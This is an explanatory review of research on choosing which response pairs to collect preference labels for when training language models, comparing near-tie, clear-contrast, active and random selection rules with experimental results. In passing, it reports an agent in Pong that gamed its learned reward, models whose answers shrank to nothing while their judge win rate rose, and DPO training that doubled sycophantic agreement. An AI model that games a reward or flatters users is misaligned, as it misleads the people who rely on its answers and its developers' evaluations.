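The dataset has one fixed answer per pair, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when a learner keeps returning to the same near-tie. This matters because it is doubtful that a developer should pay to get every pair right. If raters split 51–49, they barely care which output they get, and a reward model that reverses the order does little harm. Zhao and Jun point out that a reward model also has to rank the losing responses. That is a good reason to learn about differences raters notice, but it hardly justifies collecting 15,000 comparisons to resolve one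 they barely notice.

An exact tie would be worse, because the learner could never settle it and, under the greedy rule, would keep asking about it after settling everything else. The theory assumes there are no ties. In practice, a developer could set a smallest difference that matters and stop trying to resolve anything smaller, as Falahatgar and colleagues do for ordinary comparisons.

### What only close decisions can reveal

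A more basic reason to ask about close cases is that some preferences show up only in decisions where the person is nearly indifferent. This reason applies even when people answer perfectly consistently.

Suppose a content moderator sees an estimate of how likely each post is to be harmful and decides whether to remove it. The moderator thinks leaving up a harmful post is worse than removing a harmless one, and a developer wants to know how much worse. A moderator who weighs these two errors consistently will remove posts whose probability of harm is above some threshold c and leave up the rest. If leaving up a harmful post is r times as bad as removing a harmless one, then c = 1/(1 + r).

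Suppose the moderator sees only posts with a 5% or a 95% chance of being harmful, and leaves up every 5% post and removes every 95% post. The developer learns only that c is between 0.05 and 0.95, so r could be anything from 1/19 to 19. More posts of the same two kinds wouldn't narrow this range. The developer would learn much more from two closer decisions. If the moderator leaves up a post with a 30% chance of being harmful and removes one with a 35% chance, c is between 0.30 and 0.35, and missing a harmful post is about twice as bad as removing a harmless one.

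We can also work out how many decisions the developer needs to see. To estimate c to within ε, it is enough to see one decision within ε below c and one within ε above it. If posts arrive at random with density f around c, a particular one of these intervals stays empty after n posts with probability of about e^(−nfε). For a total chance of failure δ, this gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (f × ε)

If harm probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, f is 1, and estimating c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 74 posts. If posts near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes about 740. If no posts are near the threshold, no number of posts is enough. A set of decisions with many uncertain cases is therefore better for learning someone's preferences than one where the right decision is nearly always obvious.

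But these decisions are also harder to make. The choice of whether to remove a post at exactly c is close to arbitrary, and a tired or hurried moderator may decide either way on a wide range of posts around c.

Inconsistent answers also weaken the argument that close decisions are essential. A rater who always prefers accurate answers to polite ones reveals only the order of preference. If raters instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, the developer can use how often they choose each answer, such as a 75–25 split, to estimate how strong the preference is. Close pairs then give more information per answer, but moderately clear ones are informative too. The argument applies in full only where raters nearly always agree, because a 100–0 split sets a minimum on the score difference but no maximum.

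### Asking only when the model is unsure

So far the learner has chosen from a fixed list of pairs. In a deployed system, prompts arrive one at a time, and the learner has to decide whether to ask a rater about each one. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues give a method for this, AURORA, in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*. It keeps every preference model that fits the answers so far. For each new prompt, it lists the responses that at least one of those models ranks first. If the list has only one response, the learner uses it without asking anyone. If it has several, the learner picks two for a rater to compare.

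The number of questions grows at most like d²/gap², however many prompts arrive. Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how complicated the set of possible preference models is. The gap is the smallest margin, over all prompts, by which the best response beats any other. This margin is a difference in strength of preference, not a win probability's distance from one half. The method doesn't require the gap as an input, but it assumes that preferences are never circular.

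The full bound also grows with the number of possible responses, which is astronomically large for a language model. Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, removed that dependence with a method called APPO. It assumes that reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and for each prompt it does the following:

1. Pick a response at random as a baseline.
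2. Find the response with the most favourable plausible advantage over the baseline, given the data so far.
3. Measure how uncertain the reward difference between the two is, using a version of zᵀH⁻¹z without the factor p(1 − p).
4. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, don't ask a rater, and leave the model unchanged. Otherwise, draw a response from the current policy, ask a rater to compare it with the baseline and update the model.

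Ji and colleagues proved that the number of questions grows no faster than d²/gap², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and the gap is the smallest difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. Halving the gap or doubling the number of features quadruples the bound.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of prompts, but it is large. Ji and colleagues mention a dataset in which the smallest difference in reward is 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 10, or 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. With 100 features, d²/gap² is then four million, while the whole dataset has 62,000 pairs. The threshold also depends on the gap, so a developer who doesn't know the gap has to try several values.

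For experiments with language models, Ji and colleagues built a different method, ADPO, which their proof doesn't cover. It is based on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons and scores each response using the model's own probabilities. ADPO replaces the uncertainty in step 3 with the predicted difference between the two responses' scores. It requests a rater's answer only when that difference is small. Otherwise, the model labels the pair itself and trains on that label as if a rater had supplied it.

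APPO queries the overseer only when epistemic uncertainty is high, while ADPO does so whenever the model's prediction is close to 50%, even if the uncertainty is aleatoric. ADPO also never queries pairs on which the model is confidently wrong.

The savings look large. The table shows results for two language models with about 7 billion parameters, where the benchmark score is an average over three tests:

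| Model | Method | Answers used | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-Beta | DPO | 62,000 | 62.80 |
| Zephyr-Beta | ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 |
| Zephyr-Gemma | DPO | 6,751 | 64.67 |
| Zephyr-Gemma | ADPO | 3,652 | 67.24 |

More than three quarters of Zephyr-Beta's improvement came from one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On two tests in which GPT-4 models judged open-ended answers, ADPO did slightly worse than DPO with Zephyr-Beta but better with Zephyr-Gemma.

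It is less clear that choosing the right questions produced these gains. When Ji and colleagues removed the model's own labels and only skipped the confident pairs, Zephyr-Beta scored 62.90, almost the same as ordinary DPO, using 34,000 answers, or 45% fewer. But ordinary DPO had also nearly stopped improving by then, after about 30,000 answers on one test and between 15,000 and 20,000 on the other two. A developer who stopped ordinary DPO early might have needed about as few answers without choosing which pairs to ask about.

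The model also got many of its own labels wrong. Of about 44,000 that it supplied late in training, 76% matched the dataset, and no rater would have had a chance to correct the more than 10,000 errors. The model labelled a pair only if its predicted probability was at least 79%, so it was somewhat overconfident. The improvement on the benchmarks suggests that the errors did little harm, but the benchmarks can't show whether they had a pattern, such as always favouring longer answers.

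The experiment took its answers from existing datasets instead of collecting them from raters. In the larger dataset, UltraFeedback, the answers came from an AI judge.

### Chatbot Arena's voters

Chatbot Arena used a related rule with real people. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024. Users write their own prompts and don't see the models' names until they have voted. With more than 50 models, there are over 1,200 possible pairs, and the site has to decide which pair each visitor sees. At first it favoured pairs of models with similar performance. The researchers then developed a rule based on how much one more vote would shrink the confidence interval for a pair's win rate:

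chance of showing a pair ∝ s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and s is the estimated standard deviation of those votes after reweighting. The site draws a pair at random, with better odds for pairs whose intervals are expected to shrink more. Because every pair has a known chance of appearing, the researchers can correct for the uneven sampling by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs.

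The rule depends mostly on how many votes a pair already has. If s is equal for two pairs, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as one with 400. Closeness matters much less. For ordinary unweighted votes, the standard deviation is 0.5 when voters split evenly and 0.3 when they split 90–10, so with equal vote counts, an evenly split pair is less than twice as likely to appear as a 90–10 pair. The rule also continues to select a pair after the winner is clear, whereas Zhao and Jun's rule stops.

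Chiang and colleagues used simulation to measure how many fewer votes their rule needs than random choice. They fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 real votes and drew artificial votes from the fitted model. To estimate the table of win rates to a given precision, their rule needed 4,400 votes and random choice needed 6,800, so the rule needed 35% fewer. For the scores that determine the ranking, the rule needed 16,400 votes and random choice needed 17,200, a reduction of only 5%. One likely reason for the smaller reduction is that a score combines votes from all of a model's match-ups, so it matters less which match-ups the votes come from.

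Voters' mistakes can also make pairs look closer than they are. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck a sample of votes, using search engines to verify the facts. Ordinary users had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of cases, while the two students preferred it in 89% and 87%. The researchers attribute most of the extra disagreement to users making errors or missing factual mistakes in the answers. A rule that favors close pairs will therefore collect more votes on match-ups where users are careless, even though the difference in quality may be clear.

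Later work has cast doubt on the reliability of the rankings. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, studied 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. They searched for the most influential votes and found that removing five of them changed which model came first. Reversing three votes or adding nine also changed the top model. Other researchers have shown that people can manipulate the site's rankings by injecting votes, and have criticized developers for reporting results selectively.

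These five votes came from a deliberate search, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that randomly chosen changes hardly affected the overall order. A ranking can only be this sensitive if two models are almost level at the top, and no sampling rule could separate them with few comparisons. When the researchers required one model to overtake another by more than the margin of error, they needed 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. Chatbot Arena's method already accounts for near-ties by giving models the same rank when their confidence intervals overlap.

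Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a way to choose match-ups that estimates how much each possible comparison would reduce the uncertainty in a particular model's score, then picks the one with the largest effect. They report that this reduced the uncertainty with fewer votes than a rule like Chatbot Arena's, which estimates each pair's win rate separately.

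## The case for showing clear contrasts

Raters are most likely to pick the worse output when two outputs are nearly tied. If 55% of raters prefer the better output, one judgement on each of 1,000 such pairs gives about 450 labels that favour the worse one. If 95% prefer the better output, only about 50 labels do. Preference datasets often have a single judgement per pair, so these errors end up in the training data.

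The theory that favours near-ties is about estimating scores precisely. For that purpose, a lopsided pair adds little information, because the developer could have predicted which answer the overseer would prefer. But many developers skip the reward model and use DPO, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If both answers are excellent, DPO still pushes the model away from one of them, and the differences the model learns from may be accidental.

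### The delta learning hypothesis

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one, even if it already writes better answers than both. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers.

The first test of this used an artificial goal, writing as many bold section headings as possible. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training.

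| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation brought the number of headings the model used down towards three. Training on the comparisons made it add headings until it was turning nearly every word into one, because a pair shows which direction is better but not how far to go.

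Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of its angle to the correct direction. Let a₀ be the cosine for the student, a_c for a stronger teacher and a_r for a weaker one. Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's answers moves it along the difference between the two teachers' directions. At first, its cosine changes at a rate proportional to

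(a_c − a_r) × (1 − a₀²) − a₀ × overlap

The overlap is large when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's errors. For example, cosines of 0.6 for the student, 0.3 for the stronger teacher and 0.1 for the weaker one correspond to accuracies of about 70%, 60% and 53%. The first term is then 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, so the student improves if the overlap is below about 0.21. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero. But language models trained on similar data may well share mistakes, which would weaken the guarantee.

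The practical test used Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had collected answers from much larger models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues instead took answers from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and always labelled the larger model's answer as better, without using a judge. Training on these pairs raised Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, its choices matched the size-based labels 80.5% of the time.

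Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, results improved as the average gap between the paired answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made Tülu worse than before training. Geng and colleagues suspect that both answers were so much better than Tülu's own that DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour.

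Other developers have taken up the idea. The team behind the open model family Olmo took answers that no longer helped in ordinary training and paired them with even worse ones (*Olmo 3*, 2025). In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematical reasoning. Widening the gap between the models that wrote the answers made little difference to its mathematics but steadily improved its results in science and coding. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality, as rated by an AI judge, worked at least as well as training on all 16,500.

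### Two rules for finding contrasts

Labelling by model size works only where the larger model is reliably better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) introduces two rules for selecting a contrasting pair of answers to each prompt. A judge then decides which answer is better. Both rules estimate each answer's score with 20 small reward models, whose disagreement sets the margin of error, as in the 2024 Google DeepMind experiments.

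Double Reversed Thompson Sampling adapts Double Thompson Sampling, which looks for two answers that could each be the best:

1. For each answer, draw a random score between the lower and upper ends of its plausible range. Take the answer with the highest draw.
2. Draw new scores for all the answers, and take the one with the lowest draw.
3. If both steps gave the same answer, repeat step 2. After a set number of failures, pick a different answer at random.

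DeltaUCB has no random element. "UCB" stands for upper confidence bound, the top of the plausible range:

1. For each possible pair, subtract the bottom of one answer's range from the top of the other's. This is the largest difference in quality that the data allow.
2. Choose the pair with the largest result.

In both cases the judge compares the two answers, and the learner updates its reward models after every 64 prompts. Here is an invented example with four answers to one prompt:

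| Answer | Estimated score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.0 to 3.0 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

Double Reversed Thompson Sampling always takes D as the worse answer. It pairs D with A two thirds of the time and with B otherwise. DeltaUCB chooses B and D, whose scores could differ by as much as 4.5. Double Thompson Sampling would compare A with B.

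Melikidze and colleagues tested two other dueling bandit rules, and both would also choose A and B. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case result and pairs it with the answer that produces that worst case.

### The ActiveUltraFeedback experiment

Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered each of about 60,000 prompts. Each rule then picked one pair of answers per prompt. The judge, another language model called Qwen3-235B, rated answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The answer with the higher average was labelled preferred.

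Melikidze and colleagues used each rule's pairs to train a language model and a reward model, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They trained the language model with DPO and scored it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares open-ended answers with those of a reference model. They scored the reward model on a separate benchmark. The table shows the gains on a scale from 0 to 1, along with the judge's average ratings of the answers in each set of pairs.

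| Rule | Gain, trained model | Gain, reward model | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Reversed Thompson Sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after judging every answer | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| Large Qwen 3 model over small one, no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
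| Double Thompson Sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |

Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB found good answers, with average ratings close to 4.9, but paired them with answers nearly as good. That left a rating gap of only 0.2 or 0.3 for DPO to learn from. Random pairs had a gap of almost 1, and the two contrast rules had gaps of more than 2.5. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that looking for the best answer is the wrong goal when producing training pairs.

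InfoMax failed for a different reason. It mostly chose small, older models because their erratic quality made outcomes hard to predict, so it often paired one mediocre answer with another.

Studies disagree somewhat about whether the contrast matters more than the quality of the preferred answer. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answer limits how much the model can improve, and that making the rejected answer worse helps little once the contrast is sufficient. In the table, random pairs and the fixed Qwen pair have preferred answers of almost equal quality, yet the Qwen pair produced three times the gain. This suggests that the contrast matters more, although the two sets of answers also differ in style and variety.

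For the reward model, the fixed Qwen pair drops from first to last, and InfoMax moves slightly ahead of random choice, though by less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful. A reward model has to score answers of every kind, and they attribute the Qwen pair's poor result to its lack of variety.

The contrast rules also needed far fewer comparisons. The trained model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules than with 60,000 chosen at random or by a bandit rule. The reduction was much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match the result of training on the full dataset without active choice.

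Over five runs, the trained model's average gain was +0.114 with Double Reversed Thompson Sampling and +0.101 with DeltaUCB, still more than double the gain from random pairs. The reward model's average gains were +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as random choice achieved in its single run. So there is good evidence that clear contrasts help DPO, but little that they help a reward model.

AlpacaEval 2 also accounts for about half of the trained model's gain. Without it, Double Reversed Thompson Sampling gains 0.083 and random choice 0.036.

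The choice of training method matters too. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Reversed Thompson Sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |

With IPO, Double Thompson Sampling performed on par with random choice and DeltaUCB. Much of the harm from pairing good answers with each other therefore seems specific to DPO.

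The contrast rules also need a pool that includes some bad answers. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest models, the gain from Double Reversed Thompson Sampling fell from +0.112 to +0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was +0.090. A developer who samples every answer from one strong model might not get enough contrast. Double Thompson Sampling did well with a single model's responses in the Google DeepMind experiments, but those experiments trained only a reward model.

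### What the AI judge leaves untested

The experiment didn't test whether clear contrasts get more reliable labels from people. Qwen3-235B rated each answer separately and without randomness, so it would have given the same pair the same label every time. Human raters see both answers together, get tired and disagree most about near-ties. These differences could make the contrast rules look even better with people than they did with the AI judge.

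But a contrast that is clear to an AI judge may not be clear to a human rater. On a standard set of human judgements, Qwen3-235B agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. An answer it rates 2 for a factual error might look good to someone who doesn't check the fact. Qwen3-235B was also one of the 30 models supplying answers, so any bias towards its own style would have affected the labels.

Paying raters for these comparisons is worthwhile only if their answers add something to what the developer could already guess. If one answer comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the other from a model with 0.6 billion, the developer can usually guess which one the rater will prefer. The fixed Qwen pair used no judgements and still gave the largest gain with DPO.

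### When the contrast is in style

One thing raters can add is protection against shortcuts. If the larger model always wins, a language model can learn to imitate the larger model's habits instead of its quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well a single habit predicts the label. Suppose the larger model shows some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller model in a share p_r. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess the preferred answer with accuracy

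½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce it.

Models commonly have such habits of length and formatting. Qwen3-4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs. In a dataset with many models and an AI judge, the preferred answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier could tell one pair of models apart perfectly using only formatting.

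Curci and colleagues then trained a small Olmo 2 model on each kind of data. The judged dataset raised its average score by 4.8 points, while fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 points. Answers from nine models, still without a judge, gave better results than fixed pairs for three of four other models, but the results stayed well below those from judged data.

This conflicts with the earlier successes. Geng et al. and Melikidze et al. trained Tülu 3 8B and Olmo 2 7B, while Curci et al. trained seven different models, so the value of fixed pairs may depend heavily on the starting model. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling and DeltaUCB are less prone to the problem because they draw on 30 models and use a judge. But if the rejected answers come mostly from weak models, any habit those models share will still predict the label.

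The effects can go beyond formatting. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO. The rate was higher after training on the delta learning pairs alone than after training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

### Pairs that are too hard

If clear contrasts help, a developer might also gain by throwing away hard pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested this on data that already had labels. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half and measured its loss on each pair in the other half. The loss is high when the model gives the labelled winner a low chance of winning. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process, did the same for two more splits, and used each pair's average loss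 to rank its difficulty.

They then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. Models trained on the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs did better than models trained on all of them. On the larger dataset, including the difficult half lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Sorting the easy pairs by difficulty instead of shuffling them made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. Their final method, Selective DPO, had win rates 9% to 16% higher than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

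Gao and colleagues argue that these pairs are beyond the model's ability. As evidence, they found that a model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. They also tried reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. This didn't help, so they concluded that labelling errors were not the main cause.

Reversing the labels would have helped if most of them were wrong. But the reversal test doesn't rule out that the labels were close to random, as they would be for near-ties, because reversing all of them would then leave about as many errors as before.

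The hardest pairs in this sense are those where the model gave the labelled winner a low probability, not near-ties. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gives both answers an even chance, but 2.3 if it gives the labelled winner only a 10% chance. The judge will have mislabelled some of these pairs, but others may be the cases where the model most needs correcting.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replied in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* that hard pairs are useful with a different training method. They measured difficulty by the gap between the two answers' AI ratings, which is closer to a near-tie. They first confirmed the problem by training Llama 3 8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs. The results got worse as the rating gap got smaller.

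One explanation is that when two answers are very similar, DPO can make both of them less likely, including the preferred one. The method that Pang and colleagues propose, MixDPO, avoids this by treating close pairs differently:

1. Sort the pairs from the largest rating difference to the smallest.
2. Train with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5.
3. For the other 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset, train the model to imitate the preferred answer and ignore the rejected one.

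The table shows win rates for Llama 3 8B. The length-controlled figure corrects for AI judges' bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard is a separate test with harder prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.85% | 30.43% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 and worst on Arena-Hard. Selective DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO disappeared in the length-controlled score. MixDPO was sensitive to the threshold. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1, MixDPO's length-controlled win rate fell to 6.48%. At 1.5 the win rate was 3.80%, almost the same as before any preference training.

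Pang and colleagues make a reasonable case for keeping close pairs that a developer already has, but their argument is a much weaker reason to pay raters to judge such pairs. MixDPO uses the preferred answer as an example to copy, and when two answers are almost equally good, the other one would probably have worked nearly as well.

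## The case for choosing at random

Most of the rules described so far use a model's predictions to choose the next pair. Random choice doesn't, so a developer can draw all the pairs in advance and send them to every rater at once, without retraining a model between batches. Random pairs also cover the full range of prompts and answers and give a neutral sample of raters' judgments.

The main argument for random choice is that active rules often fail to beat it. ActiveUltraFeedback (Melikidze et al.), for example, found that random pairs were better for DPO than pairs chosen by Double Thompson Sampling. Other results have been mixed, including those from before researchers applied these methods to language models.

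### Robots and video games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, predicted which clip in a pair a person would prefer. The researchers drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and asked people about those on which the three predictions varied most.

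To test this rule, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with random pairs, using a simulated rater that preferred whichever clip had the higher true score. They called the rule a crude approximation and noted that it made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving later wrote that it helped on about three quarters of the tasks.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports poor results when all the comparisons were collected at the start of training. On the game Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Having comparisons of the agent's current behaviour may have mattered more than picking the most informative ones.

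There was little money to save in any case. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. At five minutes each, 5,000 comparisons would take 417 hours, so a developer whose raters read long answers has much more to gain from a good rule for choosing comparisons.

### The 2022 experiment on summaries

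Gleave and Irving tested active choice on a language model, using nearly 93,000 comparisons that people had already made between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step they drew 16 of these comparisons at random, and a rule picked one to add to the training data. They tried four rules:

- Random choice takes any of the 16.
- Uncertainty sampling takes the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%.
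- Thompson sampling picks one reward model at random from an ensemble and takes the pair to which that model gives the highest reward.
- Maximum variance takes the pair on which the ensemble's predictions vary most, as in the 2017 experiment.

Each rule picked 4,096 comparisons to train a reward model with 417 million parameters. Over five runs, none of the three active rules led to significantly better predictions of held-out human choices than random selection did. The result was the same after 1,024 comparisons, and when the researchers tested the reward models on summaries of news articles.

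Raters' answers were much more random on some pairs than on others, and Gleave and Irving think uncertainty sampling failed because it favours pairs where the answers are nearly random. But maximum variance is supposed to avoid those pairs, since the variance is low when every member of the ensemble predicts a near-tie.

To find out what had gone wrong, they trained a reward model on the whole dataset and used it as a simulated rater. They knew the exact probability of each simulated answer, so they could measure an ensemble's error on each pair and check whether its members disagreed most where the error was largest. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 for an ensemble of 3 and peaked at 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explains only about 13% of the variation in error, so it is a weak guide to which comparisons would correct the reward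 model.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar. Each started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new final layer, then trained on a different sample of the same comparisons. If the original model misreads sarcasm, for example, all the copies may misjudge sarcastic summaries in the same way. They would then agree, and the rule would not favor comparisons involving sarcasm. The networks in the 2017 experiment did not start from a shared pretrained model, so they could differ more.

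Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of comparisons a developer needs, but it may make it harder to tell which ones would be most useful. To address this, Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several separate language models, which would be expensive, or using ensembles with thousands of members.

Later work from Google DeepMind suggests that separate language models may not be necessary. Asghari and colleagues put an ensemble of small networks on top of a single language model and used the networks' disagreement to choose pairs of answers. This method accounts for only part of their tenfold saving in feedback, because a version that picked two of sixteen answers at random also did better than standard training.

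### The 2026 experiment on newer models

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active and random choice in online DPO, where the language model keeps writing new answers as it trains. They tested Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on avoiding harm, being helpful and following instructions.

AI judges gave all the answers. They ranged from DeBERTa, a deliberately weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork and a safety-focused model called Beaver, to three versions of GPT-5. The active rule had two steps:

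1. For each prompt, sample several answers and calculate how improbable the language model considers them on average. Keep the prompts with the highest values, where the model is least sure what to write.
2. From those prompts, take the pairs of answers whose DPO scores differ most.

Oh and colleagues tested 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs of each rule. They measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model, and how much the model's average accuracy changed on seven general benchmarks. These six combinations show the range of results:

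| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
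| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Some of the differences are well within the variation between runs. Oh and colleagues suggest that new answers from a capable model are already so informative that choosing among them adds little.

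Active choice looked most useful with Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, meaning the model lost much of its general ability. In one example with the Beaver judge, the model's answers shrank from about 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70%. With active choice, average accuracy hardly changed.

This is weak evidence that active choice prevents collapse. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern on harmlessness with the DeBERTa judge, but on instruction following, active choice led to a collapse. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with active choice. The averages and spreads suggest that one of the three runs collapsed in each of these cases, which would make 6 of 81 runs with random choice and 3 of 81 with active choice. A difference that small could easily be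 chance.

The active rule also took 20 times as long: each round of choosing pairs and training took 181 seconds on one GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. That is a serious drawback when an AI judge supplies cheap answers, but it would matter much less with human raters, because three extra minutes on a GPU cost less than five minutes of a person's time.

The experiment doesn't test the case for asking about near-ties, because its rule selects uncertain prompts but then picks the pairs on which the model's scores differ most. It also isn't a good test of the case for clear contrasts. Both answers came from the same model, and that model's own scores determined which pairs counted as clear, whereas Double Reversed Thompson Sampling and DeltaUCB drew on answers from 30 models of very different quality. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that other active rules might do better.

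### ActiveDPO

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, report that a better rule does beat random choice. Their method adapts optimal design to language models. Instead of a list of features, it uses gradients, which show how the model's score for an answer would change if each of its parameters changed slightly. The method works as follows:

1. For each candidate pair, calculate the gradient of the score for each answer. Compress the gradients to 8,192 numbers and scale them to the same length, since otherwise the rule would favour short answers.
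2. Subtract one gradient from the other. This difference plays the role of z, the list of feature differences in optimal design.
3. Choose the pair whose difference is largest in directions that earlier comparisons have covered least.
4. Count that pair as covered before choosing the next one, so that a batch doesn't fill up with near-duplicates.

Lin and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, using two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions at length. In each round, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs. The rule picked 50 pairs, a reward model trained on human preferences labeled the better response in each, and the language model trained on those labels.

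The same reward model then scored the trained models' answers to 100 prompts. ActiveDPO generally scored higher than random choice for the same number of comparisons, though Lin and colleagues don't estimate how many comparisons it saves. In one case, the methods' scores had nearly converged by the last round. The researchers expect the methods to differ less with larger models and noisier data.

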